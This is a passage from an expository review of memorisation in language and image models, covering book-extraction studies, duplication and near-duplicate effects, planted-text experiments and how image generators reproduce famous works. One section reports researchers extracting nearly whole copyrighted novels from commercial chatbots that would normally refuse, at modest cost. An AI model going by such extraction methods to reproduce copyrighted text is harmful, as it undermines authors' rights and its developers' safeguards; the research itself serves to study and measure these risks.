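All three models had trained on both books. Size and training choices matter, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. But no property of the model explains why it memorised one novel and not the other. The mixed view predicts this variation between items, and repetition in the training data is the most likely cause.

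The amount recovered also depends on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Coverage of other books rose much less and levelled off.

These tests recover a book in fragments and require the tester to have the book already. Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the Harry Potter book and let it continue from its own output. It reproduced the whole 304-page book almost exactly. A word-by-word comparison of the two texts gave a similarity of 0.992 out of 1, and the differences were mostly in formatting and spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum". The team does not present this result as typical of other books.

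They also checked that their method does not produce false positives. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, produced only widely quoted passages from them, such as verses from the King James Bible. When they tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training, every continuation had a probability below $10^{-15}$, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

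### Thirteen books and four commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to study because their developers don't release the weights and train the models to refuse some requests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, and used a fourteenth, published after the models were trained, as a control. Apart from the opening words, all the text they counted came from the models. To exclude coincidental matches, they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. They then divided the total by the book's length.

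For the first Harry Potter book, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

By comparison, the longest passage Nasr's team recovered from ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984* and of two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. *1984* was the second in-copyright novel it returned nearly whole. Most of the other runs on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. None of the models could continue *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012, or the control.

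Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 produced no near-exact passage from the book, but in the samples Ahmed and colleagues inspected, it retold the opening scene in different words, with the same characters and events. They did not study this output systematically. A model that had stored only a summary of the book would behave this way, but so would one that had stored the exact text and learned not to repeat it.

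The results are a minimum for how much of these books can be extracted. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but the team recovered more text by restarting the model at each chapter. The choice of books favoured extraction, though, because the team mostly chose ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. The settings differed between models, so the table cannot be used to rank them. Neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor GPT-4.1 would normally have complied with the request. Recovering the Harry Potter book from Claude cost about $120. As with the 109 images from Stable Diffusion, the experiment shows what the models can reproduce but not how often users see it.

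Fine-tuning can also bring out text that a model memorised in earlier training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), three commercial-scale models reproduced passages of up to about 460 words after fine-tuning, from books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

### Completing a text the model never saw

A model can also complete a passage that was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected the 50-token document openings that the models could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of these openings from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. When the team also deleted passages that partly overlapped with the openings, the figure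 fell to about 1%.

Some of the surviving completions came from near-duplicates or shorter fragments that remained in the data. Others, such as counting sequences, were predictable. *Train Once, Answer All*, a 2025 study, repeated the experiment on a small OLMo model and found that many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in numerous slightly different versions.

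The 40% figure mostly shows how hard it is to remove a text from a large collection. But it is still fair to ask, for any extraction result, how often a model would complete that kind of passage if it had never seen it.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), answers this by running the same test on training text and on similar text from after the model's training. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it, then checked whether its greedy continuation was exact:

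| Length of continuation | Training passages completed | False-positive rate estimated from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The estimated false-positive rates are slightly high because the calculation adds one to the number of unseen passages the model completed. At 10 tokens, the model completed unseen passages about 24% as often as training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions are false positives. At 50 tokens, almost none are, since the model completed only one unseen passage, and that text had been available before the cutoff.

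The same comparison can set the threshold for a claim of memorisation. A researcher calculates the probability the model gives to each unseen passage, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen small share of them exceed it. A training passage counts as memorised only if its probability is above the threshold. To keep false positives rare, the threshold had to be 0.95 for 10-token continuations but only about 0.000009 for 50-token ones. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, 2.64% of the 50-token continuations counted as memorised, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones, although the model completed the shorter ones far more often.

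This reply answers Liu and colleagues' completion results fairly well. A completion is evidence of memorisation if comparable unseen text rarely gets such a high probability. But a completion cannot show that the model saw a particular copy of the text, and Cooper and colleagues accept this by treating a near-duplicate in the training data as equivalent to the text itself.

A model takes vastly fewer attempts to produce *1984* than to produce an unseen novel of the same kind. If the numbers were equal, it would be reasonable to object, as some people do, that a model that can produce any sentence will sometimes produce a copyrighted one by luck.

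### Short matches and helpful prompts

Estimates of how much text a model reproduces can depend heavily on the measurement method. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any match of five or more words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. A five-word phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. The method also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained and added up the matches from all of it.

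The prompts were another problem because each contained a detailed summary of the passage the model was to write, with its characters and events in order. The researchers excluded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a capable model could still rebuild a short phrase from words scattered across the summary. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, which should not revive memories of real books, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

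A breakdown in a later version of the paper partly supports each side. When the fine-tuning data came from a different author, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. But GPT-4o's matches of 50 words or more, which are far too long to be accidental, covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The results for a few books are therefore strong evidence of stored text, but the high average is weak evidence of it.

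Cooper also separates three things that people in copyright disputes tend to merge. Memorisation is about what the model contains, extraction is about what it outputs, and market substitution is about whether anyone would use the output instead of buying the book. Scattered phrases that only someone with the book could put in order would not replace it, even if the model had memorised every one of them.

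### Memorised but out of reach

Although false positives make memorisation look more common than it is, the usual threshold of 0.1% makes it look less common. To measure by how much, Cooper and colleagues paired books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with later, unseen books by the same authors. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the lines the later book quotes from Edgar Allan Poe. They used the highest probability of any 50-token continuation in the unseen book as the threshold for the older one. These thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$.

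By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Most of the memorised text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would appear word for word.

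They therefore propose that a passage is extractably memorised only if its probability exceeds the threshold set by comparable unseen text and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

It is less clear what the model has stored in the gap between 12.3% and 68.5%. A probability of $10^{-21}$ over 50 tokens averages about 0.38 per token. That is higher than the model's probability for any passage in a comparable new novel, so the model must have learned something specific to the passage. But it still predicts many of the words wrongly or with low confidence, so "copy" is a poor description. As with image models, a training item can affect a model's predictions even if the model can't reproduce it.

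### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

Not every exact copy comes from the same kind of memory. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages memorised by Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They divided these passages by two simple rules:

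| Category | Rule | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six duplicates in the training data | Licences, liturgy, web page boilerplate |
| Reconstruction | Repeats or counts upwards in a fixed pattern | Numbered lists, chapter indexes, tables in code |
| Recollection | Neither of these | Less common legal and religious texts, code templates |

Reconstruction fits the case for abstraction. A model that continues "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2" with "25: 0xf3" may have learned to count, and it could do so even if that list had never appeared in its training data. Exact output, apparently the best evidence for stored examples, can therefore come from a general rule. Models still produced some completions of this type after Liu's team deleted the originals.

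Recitation is weaker evidence for stored examples than it seems. The average of a thousand identical licences is the licence itself, so a prototype and an exemplar would be the same text. The clustering models from psychology fit this case best, since they would give a much-repeated passage its own cluster. In the associative memory described earlier, an example stored four times likewise outweighed nine varied ones. The Harry Potter book is probably a similar case, because many copies and excerpts of it exist online.

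Recollection most closely matches a pure exemplar theory, in which a person or model stores an individual item after meeting it only a few times. It made up 4.5% of the memorised passages in the smallest model and 11.3% in the largest, and it grew faster than the other two categories during training. Recitation always accounted for the majority. Prashanth and colleagues also found that memorised passages tended to follow unusual openings, except in reconstruction. An unusual opening may cue only one continuation, much as Medin and Schaffer's probe retrieves the items most similar to it.

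However, recollection is defined as whatever the other two categories leave over, so it may include misclassified examples of both. The test for reconstruction detects only repetition and counting, and much of the recollected code followed other templates. Many of the recollected legal and religious texts looked like slight variants of common ones. A statistical model trained to predict which passages Pythia would memorise did better overall when it treated the categories separately, but it often wrongly predicted recollection.

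Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether recitation, reconstruction and recollection correspond to different processes inside Pythia. If so, a second network should be able to tell the categories apart using only Pythia's attention weights, which record how much it draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The researchers scored each scheme by its worst-recognised category, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The scheme with these three categories and unmemorised text scored 64.7, and the network misclassified recollection most often. A simpler scheme scored 89.0. Its categories are unmemorised text, text that Pythia can largely guess from the opening, and all other memorised text, which the researchers call recall.

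Dentan's team concludes that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion, because attention was similar for a rare passage and a licence repeated a thousand times. They also cite evidence that language models need at least a few dozen repetitions to memorise random strings. But attention patterns reflect how the network retrieves a passage, not how many exposures it needed to memorise it. The image model Imagen copied three images that were unique in its training data, so rare items can leave exact copies in at least some large models.

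## What repetition in the training data does

Most of the passages that Pythia reproduced word for word had at least six duplicates in its training data, and the best-known search for copies in Stable Diffusion looked mainly at the most duplicated training images. Repetition evidently encourages copying, but prototype and exemplar theories disagree about how. The effect also depends on the kind of repetition. A dataset may contain exact copies of one item, such as a software licence that appears on thousands of websites; near-duplicates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates; or many different items of one concept, such as photographs of a thousand lighthouses.

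| Training data | If models store examples | If models learn abstractions | If one model does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of one item | The item comes out in proportion to its copies, and items with one copy come out too | The average shifts towards the item, but outputs still vary around it | The item comes out whole once it has enough copies, and hardly ever before that |
| Near-duplicates of one item | Individual versions come out, each with its own details | The shared part comes out exactly and the details vary | The same, except that a version with many copies of its own comes out whole |
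| Many different items of one concept | Individual items come out, or mosaics of their parts | New items come out | New items come out, apart from any with many copies |

Exact copies are the most useful test because the prototype and exemplar accounts predict different things for them. The lighthouses are the least useful, since a picture assembled from small parts can look new.

### Nine copies of one training point

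The ideal denoiser treats every copy as a separate training item, so an item with $k_i$ copies gets $k_i$ times the weight:

$$D(y, \sigma) = \frac{\sum_i k_i\, x_i \, e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i k_i\, e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

In the earlier example, the training points were 0 and 10 and the noisy input was 4. At noise 5, the point 0 had about 1.5 times the weight of 10 because it was slightly closer to the input. Nine copies of 10 together outweigh 0, and the estimate rises from 4.0 to 8.6. At noise 1, the point 0 had about 22,000 times the weight of a single 10. Nine copies reduce that ratio to about 2,400, and the estimate rises only from 0.0005 to 0.004.

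Copies multiply an item's weight by the same factor at every noise level, whereas the advantage of being close to the noisy input grows much larger as the noise falls. Repetition therefore matters most in the early steps of generation, before the outcome is settled. The table follows the same four steps as before, starting from 4, and adds the linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and variance of its training data.

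| Denoiser | Copies of 10 | Estimate at noise 5 | Estimate at noise 1 | End of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 4.01 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Ideal | 9 | 8.58 | 0.004 | 10 |
| Linear | 1 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 4.35 |
| Linear | 9 | 7.68 | 4.50 | 6.76 |

With one copy of each point, the ideal denoiser reached 10 from every start above 5. With nine copies of 10, it reaches 10 from every start above about 1.2. For the linear denoiser, the extra copies raise the mean from 5 to 9 and shrink the variance from 25 to 9, but its outputs still spread around the mean rather than concentrating at 10.

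Samples that start below 1.2 still end at exactly 0. The ideal denoiser therefore copies an item that appears once in the training data just as accurately as one that appears nine times, but less often. A sampler that matched the training frequencies perfectly would produce 0 a tenth of the time.

### Measurements from 2021 to 2023

The standard measurements come from the early 2020s and from models much smaller than today's. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues examined four widely used text collections. In C4, a large collection of web pages, they found a 61-word passage of filler text about wedding decorations that occurred 61,036 times, even though its makers had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs from C4.

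Lee's team then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on two cleaned versions. They made one version by deleting any run of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere, and the other by deleting whole documents that nearly matched another document. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt, and the team measured the share of tokens that belonged to a copied run of 50 or more. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.93% for the original model, 0.14% for the model without repeated runs and 0.19% for the model without near-duplicate documents. Cleaning did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

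Given the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, the original model reproduced the continuation almost exactly more than 40% of the time. The models trained on cleaned data did so less often, but they still copied duplicated documents more than unique ones.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2022) measured how the number of copies of a passage in the training data affects how often a model generates it. Models generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. A model that sampled passages directly from its training data would generate it only ten times as often, and would generate single-copy passages far more often than the language models did. A model trained on deduplicated text emitted about one-twentieth as much of its training data.

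*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported that the amount of training text a model reproduces grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Each doubling of any of these adds roughly the same amount. This growth is not directly comparable with Kandpal's thousandfold jump, which looks steeper. Carlini's team used the standard continuation test, which a model can pass at most 100% of the time, while Kandpal's team counted how often a passage appeared when the model wrote freely.

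For images, Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a diffusion model on the rest. The model produced 986 copies of training images in about a million outputs, down from 1,280 before deduplication, so most copies in this small dataset evidently did not depend on duplicates. The team expected deduplication to help much more with large collections, because the link between copying and duplication was far stronger in Stable Diffusion. Most of the images they extracted from it had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, although the search favoured such images. A hundred copies would be only about one in a million of the training images.

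### Why a few copies make such a difference

The ideal denoiser copies every training image, so it doesn't explain why real models are so much more likely to copy repeated ones. The most convincing explanation is training time. By Favero's analysis, a network learns an image with $k$ copies $k$ times as fast as an image with one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each step removes $k/(100n)$ of the remaining error, where $n$ is the number of training images. With a million images and 10 million training steps, the network has removed about 10% of the error for an image with one copy, 63% for an image with ten copies and more than 99.99% for an image with 100. If training stops then, the network is close to the ideal denoiser for the most repeated image and far from it for the others.

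In text, the effect is steeper because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. At 0.80 per token, a 50-token passage has a probability of about 0.000014. If extra copies raise the per-token probability to 0.92, the passage's probability rises to about 0.015, roughly 1,000 times as high. A modest gain in how well the model has learned a passage can therefore produce a jump like the one Kandpal's team measured.

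Capacity probably matters too. If a network can't store every image, storing one that appears a thousand times reduces the training error a thousand times as much as storing one that appears once. The way researchers searched for copies explains part of the gap for Stable Diffusion, but it doesn't explain the language results, because Kandpal's team also counted passages that appear only once.

All three reasons concern how close a network comes to storing its examples, so the rare extraction of items that appear only once in the training data does not show that the network has replaced them with an average.

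### Planting text on purpose

The measurements above don't isolate the effect of repetition, because repeated text on the web also differs in other ways from unrepeated text. Licences, menus and advertisements are often simple and formulaic, so a model may reproduce them because they are easy to predict rather than because they appeared often in the training data. To separate these causes, researchers have to choose at random which texts to repeat.

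In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They collected book passages, chat logs, test questions and invented biographies, and randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. They also removed 7,540 training documents that already matched one of the items, so the counts were close to exact. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set. The items that were never inserted provide the matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues ask for before anyone claims memorisation.

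The simplest test uses the model's prediction error on each item. For the model with 8 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen inserted item has a lower error than a comparable item that was left out. A value of 0.5 means inserted items are no more likely than left-out items to have the lower error.

| Copies inserted | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions |
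|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An item that appears once in the training data is almost undetectable, whereas one that appears 64 times is unmistakable. Other tests did somewhat better at low counts, but none came close to certainty with a single copy. Larger models needed fewer copies. Repetition also improved the model's predictions before the model could reproduce the text. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the prediction error, but the model did not start to reproduce the exact text until there were 16 copies.

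Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies left a weaker memory in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. So the strength of the memory depends on an item's share of the training data, as Favero's analysis predicts for image models.

In separate runs, the team inserted all the copies during only one part of training. A model trained on the copies only in the first quarter had not memorised the items by the end of training, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Favero's simplified picture does not cover this result, and neither the ideal denoiser nor Hintzman's memory model accounts for the order of the training items. In a network, later training changes the same weights that hold the earlier items, and copies spread across training seem to work partly by refreshing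 a memory that would otherwise fade.

### Near-copies add up

Exact counts leave out the versions of a passage that differ by a few words. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much these contribute. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and continued the training of four small open models on data that contained each passage together with altered versions of it. They then tested how reliably the model's predictions revealed which passages it had seen, and compared the result with models that had seen only exact copies. If $n$ altered versions leave the same trace as $\nu$ exact copies, one altered version is worth

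$$\rho = \frac{\nu}{n}$$

exact copies. Ten versions with the effect of 6.5 exact copies would give $\rho = 0.65$.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value of one version, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 10% of token pairs put in the opposite order | 0.53 |
| Cut into 20-token pieces scattered through the data | 0.48 |
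| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The ranges for replaced tokens cover all four models, and the other figures are for GPT-Neo 1.3B only. Shilov and colleagues call the effect mosaic memory because a model pieces together its memory of a passage from overlapping fragments of similar texts.

The model mostly memorizes wording rather than meaning. Replacing 15 tokens at random ruins the sense of a passage, but a copy altered this way still contributed 0.43 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, more than any paraphrase did. Paraphrases contributed more when they kept more of the original wording. Those by GPT-4o shared an average of 29 four-token runs with the original and contributed 0.34 times as much as an exact copy, while those by Llama 3 8B shared about 8 and contributed 0.13 times as much. Shilov and colleagues caution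 that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

This looks like the text version of Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics, with fragments as the exemplars. It could also be averaging. If ten versions of a passage each have different random errors, most of them agree at every position, and a memory that pooled them would recover the original wording, as the associative memory recovered its archetype. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the original passage was always in the training data. Liu and colleagues' deletion test is closer to the case of an unseen prototype, since some of their models completed passages when only near-duplicates of them remained.

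Near-duplicates are very common. Shilov's team searched part of SlimPajama, a training collection of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They looked at passages with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each also had around 4,000 versions within 14 edits. If each version counts for at least 0.6 of an exact copy, as the experiments suggest, the versions add the equivalent of at least 2,400 copies, more than the exact copies themselves. One common source is Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ only in the name and a few facts.

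The usual cleaning method, which deletes exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, would leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each of these passages. That helps explain why Lee's models still copied duplicated documents after training on cleaned data. It also casts doubt on older measurements of how copying varies with repetition. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30% of the duplicated passages in the Pile, a standard training collection, also had a version with at most four tokens changed. A passage counted as having ten copies may therefore have had the effect of many more, which could make copying seem to start at fewer repetitions than it does.

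### Rewording a fact

Paraphrasing a passage in the training data does little to help a model recite it, but can greatly help the model use the information in it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2024), using biographies of invented people. When the training text described each person in only one fixed wording, a model could memorise the biographies and still fail to answer simple questions, such as where someone was born, even after practising on questions about other people. The model could answer when the training text described each person in several wordings, but repeating the fixed wording did not have the same effect.

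A plausible reason is that a model that sees only one wording can predict the birthplace from all the words before it. When the wording varies, the person's name is the only reliable clue, so the model has to connect the birthplace to the name.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar test at a larger scale, training models on reworded versions of their biographies instead of exact copies. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-weight model trained on reworded biographies recovered personal details more accurately than the model trained on exact copies when the prompt gave only a person's name. The exact-copy model did best when the prompt reproduced the biography up to the missing detail.

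This is some of the best evidence that repetition has two effects. Exact repetition strengthens one particular string of words, as one would expect from an exemplar theory, while varied repetition gives the model something it can use in contexts it never saw, which people usually call an abstraction. But this abstraction is a fact about one person, not the average of a category, so the result provides little evidence about prototypes in the psychologists' sense.

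Training on a question does not always help a model answer it in a different wording or layout. Models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, could not answer the original questions. On WinoGrande, a pronoun-resolution test, models that had seen questions in a multiple-choice layout did worse on the same questions in a fill-in-the-blank layout than on questions they had never seen. Adding test questions to the training data also gave almost no improvement on other questions of the same kind. Wei's team suspects that a handful of examples is too few for a model to learn the task itself.

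### Few copies and many

The number of copies in the training data predicts copying well, with exceptions in both directions. Nasr's team, who found Imagen's copies of three unique images, also planted pictures of random noise in a diffusion model's training data, in varying numbers of copies, and scored how much the model's errors revealed about each picture. Some pictures reached the highest possible score after only two insertions, and scores did not rise steadily with further copies. Random noise has nothing in common with other pictures, so a network can learn it only as an individual item. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the test sets, even though a single copy barely affects the prediction errors. If only a few exposures can improve an answer, rare examples may be worth learning for the reason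 Feldman gives, even if the model can never recite them.

Most images that are heavily repeated in the training data are never reproduced, as the 109 copies from 350,000 captions show. Webster compared copied images with other highly duplicated ones and found that the copied images were more often repeated with the same caption. This makes sense for a model that learns to draw a picture from its caption. An image that appears a hundred times under one caption trains the model on the same pairing a hundred times, while an image with a hundred different captions trains it on each pairing only once.

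In an experiment by Wei's team, varied discussion of a book in the training data did little to help models recite the book itself. The team inserted short passages from popular and unpopular books on Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books, into the training data at the same rates. They expected the models to memorise the popular books more easily, because the rest of the data would discuss them more. The 1-billion-weight model showed no noticeable difference and the 8-billion-weight model only a slight one.

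Under the mixed view, unusual items should also be easier to memorise than typical ones with the same number of copies. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) tested a related idea on models with about 0.1 to 6 billion weights, using an estimate of each passage's structural complexity. When passages had few copies, models of every size memorised the complex ones less often. Between 10 and 100 copies, the smallest models memorised complex passages slightly more often, perhaps because they could not compress them into anything simpler. In text, complexity seems to make a passage less likely to be memorised until it has been repeated often enough.

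## Famous images, characters and puzzles

A well-known painting appears on the web in thousands of reproductions, usually near its title, and a well-known riddle appears on thousands of pages with its answer. An iconic concept is one that wide repetition has tied to a single image, text or design. Models copy repeated items more than others, so they should copy icons most. Sometimes they do, but a model given a famous name can also produce a recognisable picture that matches no original.

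### One picture or many

Some icons have one canonical image. Every reproduction of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* shows nearly the same thing. A president or a cartoon character appears in thousands of different pictures that share only certain features. The theories agree about *The Scream* and disagree about characters like Snoopy, the dog from the *Peanuts* comic strip:

| Theory | Prompt: *The Scream* | Prompt: Snoopy |
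|---|---|---|
| Models store examples | A copy | A copy of one drawing, or a mosaic of pieces from several |
| Models store one average | A copy | The same typical drawing every time, blurred where the originals differ |
| Models learn what stays constant and how the rest varies | A copy | A new drawing with the constant features |
| One model does both | A copy | A new drawing, unless one drawing has many copies of its own |

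The average of near-identical reproductions of a painting is the painting itself, as with the much-repeated software licences. A model's copy of a painting therefore doesn't favour any of the theories, and public figures and characters are the better test.

When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable portrait. The four nearest training images were all at a distance of more than 0.3 from it, twice the team's limit for a copy, so the team did not count the portrait as memorised. A shifted copy can fail that test, so the model could still have taken the face from one photograph. The team also points out that a new picture of a real person can harm that person's privacy, just as a copy can.

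Copyright scholars call the same pattern in characters the "Snoopy problem". Midjourney and Stable Diffusion readily draw Snoopy on his doghouse without exactly matching any one drawing, whereas attempts to make them reproduce a particular Dalí painting have produced only pictures in his style. Copyright can protect a character as well as an individual drawing, so a new picture of Snoopy may infringe even though no test for copies would flag it.

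A single pixel average of Snoopy drawings cannot explain how a generator draws him in new poses. Averaging can preserve a furnished room that stays the same in every copy of a template, but it would blur Snoopy's ears and nose, which change position and angle from one drawing to the next. The generator must either have learned something about his design that holds across poses or be very good at fitting together fragments of old drawings.

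### Recognition and reuse, scored separately

Most copy detectors give one similarity score, which cannot distinguish a new image of a famous subject from a partial copy. In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) therefore scored recognition and reuse separately. They selected 767 works from Wikidata, a public database, each linked to more than 20 language editions of Wikipedia. Of these, 374 are works with one canonical image, such as paintings, photographs and album covers, and 393 are films, series and animations, which have many possible images. Each prompt was only the work's title. They left out titles that contain a proper name, such as *Mona Lisa*, because names are unusually strong cues.

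Five models each generated ten pictures per title. A picture counted as recognised if its CLIP similarity to the canonical image was above 0.7. For films and series, the researchers collected a set of images from a web search and used the closest match. They then divided each recognised picture into 16 tiles and counted the share that closely matched a tile anywhere in the reference images. The combined score rewards pictures that are recognisable without being copies:

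$$\text{transformation} = \text{recognition} \times (1 - \text{reuse})$$

If six of the ten pictures are recognisable and, on average, four of their 16 tiles match the original, recognition is 0.6, reuse is 0.25 and transformation is 0.45.

In a calibration test, the reuse score was 0.97 for exact copies, 0.51 for pictures with half their tiles copied and 0.02 for unrelated pictures. The researchers also asked 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs of still images. The recognition test matched the majority judgment 91% of the time. The reuse score correlated well with people's ratings overall (0.71) but poorly for partial reuse (0.35), which people also find hardest to judge.

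| Model | Still images: recognition | Still images: reuse | Films and series: recognition | Films and series: reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Flux Schnell | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

For still images, Imagen 4 recognised and reused the most works, and Flux Schnell the fewest. Stable Diffusion 3 matched Imagen 4's combined score of 0.45 by reusing less. The method probably explains part of the higher recognition scores for films, since a generated picture had to resemble only one of many reference images.

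Recognition and reuse were correlated, at 0.58 for still images and 0.40 for films. But even among works that a model recognised almost every time, the amount of the original it reused varied widely. For still images in this group, average reuse was 0.34 to 0.42 for Imagen 4, Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, but 0.15 for Flux Schnell.

Only 12% to 27% of recognised works had a transformation score above 0.8, depending on the model and the type of work. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic conclude that models rarely generalise about these works, but the threshold is strict. With ten pictures per title, a work passes only if all ten are recognisable and less than a fifth of their tiles match, or if nine are recognisable and less than about a ninth match. A model that drew a famous painting in a completely new way would fail if only seven of its ten pictures were recognisable. The average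 reuse scores suggest that a typical recognised picture keeps a motif and perhaps a quarter of the tiles from the original, and changes the rest.

No theory in the first table predicts this for a work with one canonical image. It probably happens because the web also holds parodies, merchandise and photographs of the painting on a museum wall, often under the same title, so the model trains on some variety even here. For example, the title "The Dark Side of the Moon" typically produces prisms and rainbows from Pink Floyd's album cover, in arrangements that the cover does not have.

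### What makes a work recognisable to a model

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic tested how much depends on the exact title by changing the prompts in two ways. They either replaced one word with a near-synonym, so that "The Scream" became "The Shriek", or replaced the whole title with a plain description of the picture. Recognition fell for all five models, and usually fell further with the synonym. The models depended heavily on the familiar wording, whereas a person who knows the painting would probably guess what "The Shriek" meant. When a work was still recognisable, the generated pictures reused less of the original. An exact title therefore seems to work partly as a cue for one stored image, much as a book's exact opening words can cue a language model to recite it.

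They also examined which works Stable Diffusion 2.1 recognised. The model's full training set is not public, so they used a collection of 400 million captioned images in its place. Works whose titles were unlike other captions in the collection were more recognisable, with a correlation of 0.50 for still images and 0.44 for films. For still images, age mattered even more, and older works were more recognisable (a correlation of −0.63 with the year of creation). The number of related pictures in the collection had only a modest effect. *The Kiss* and *Wish You Were Here* appear there often, but the model almost never produced the famous image for either title, presumably because many unrelated pictures have the same words in their captions.

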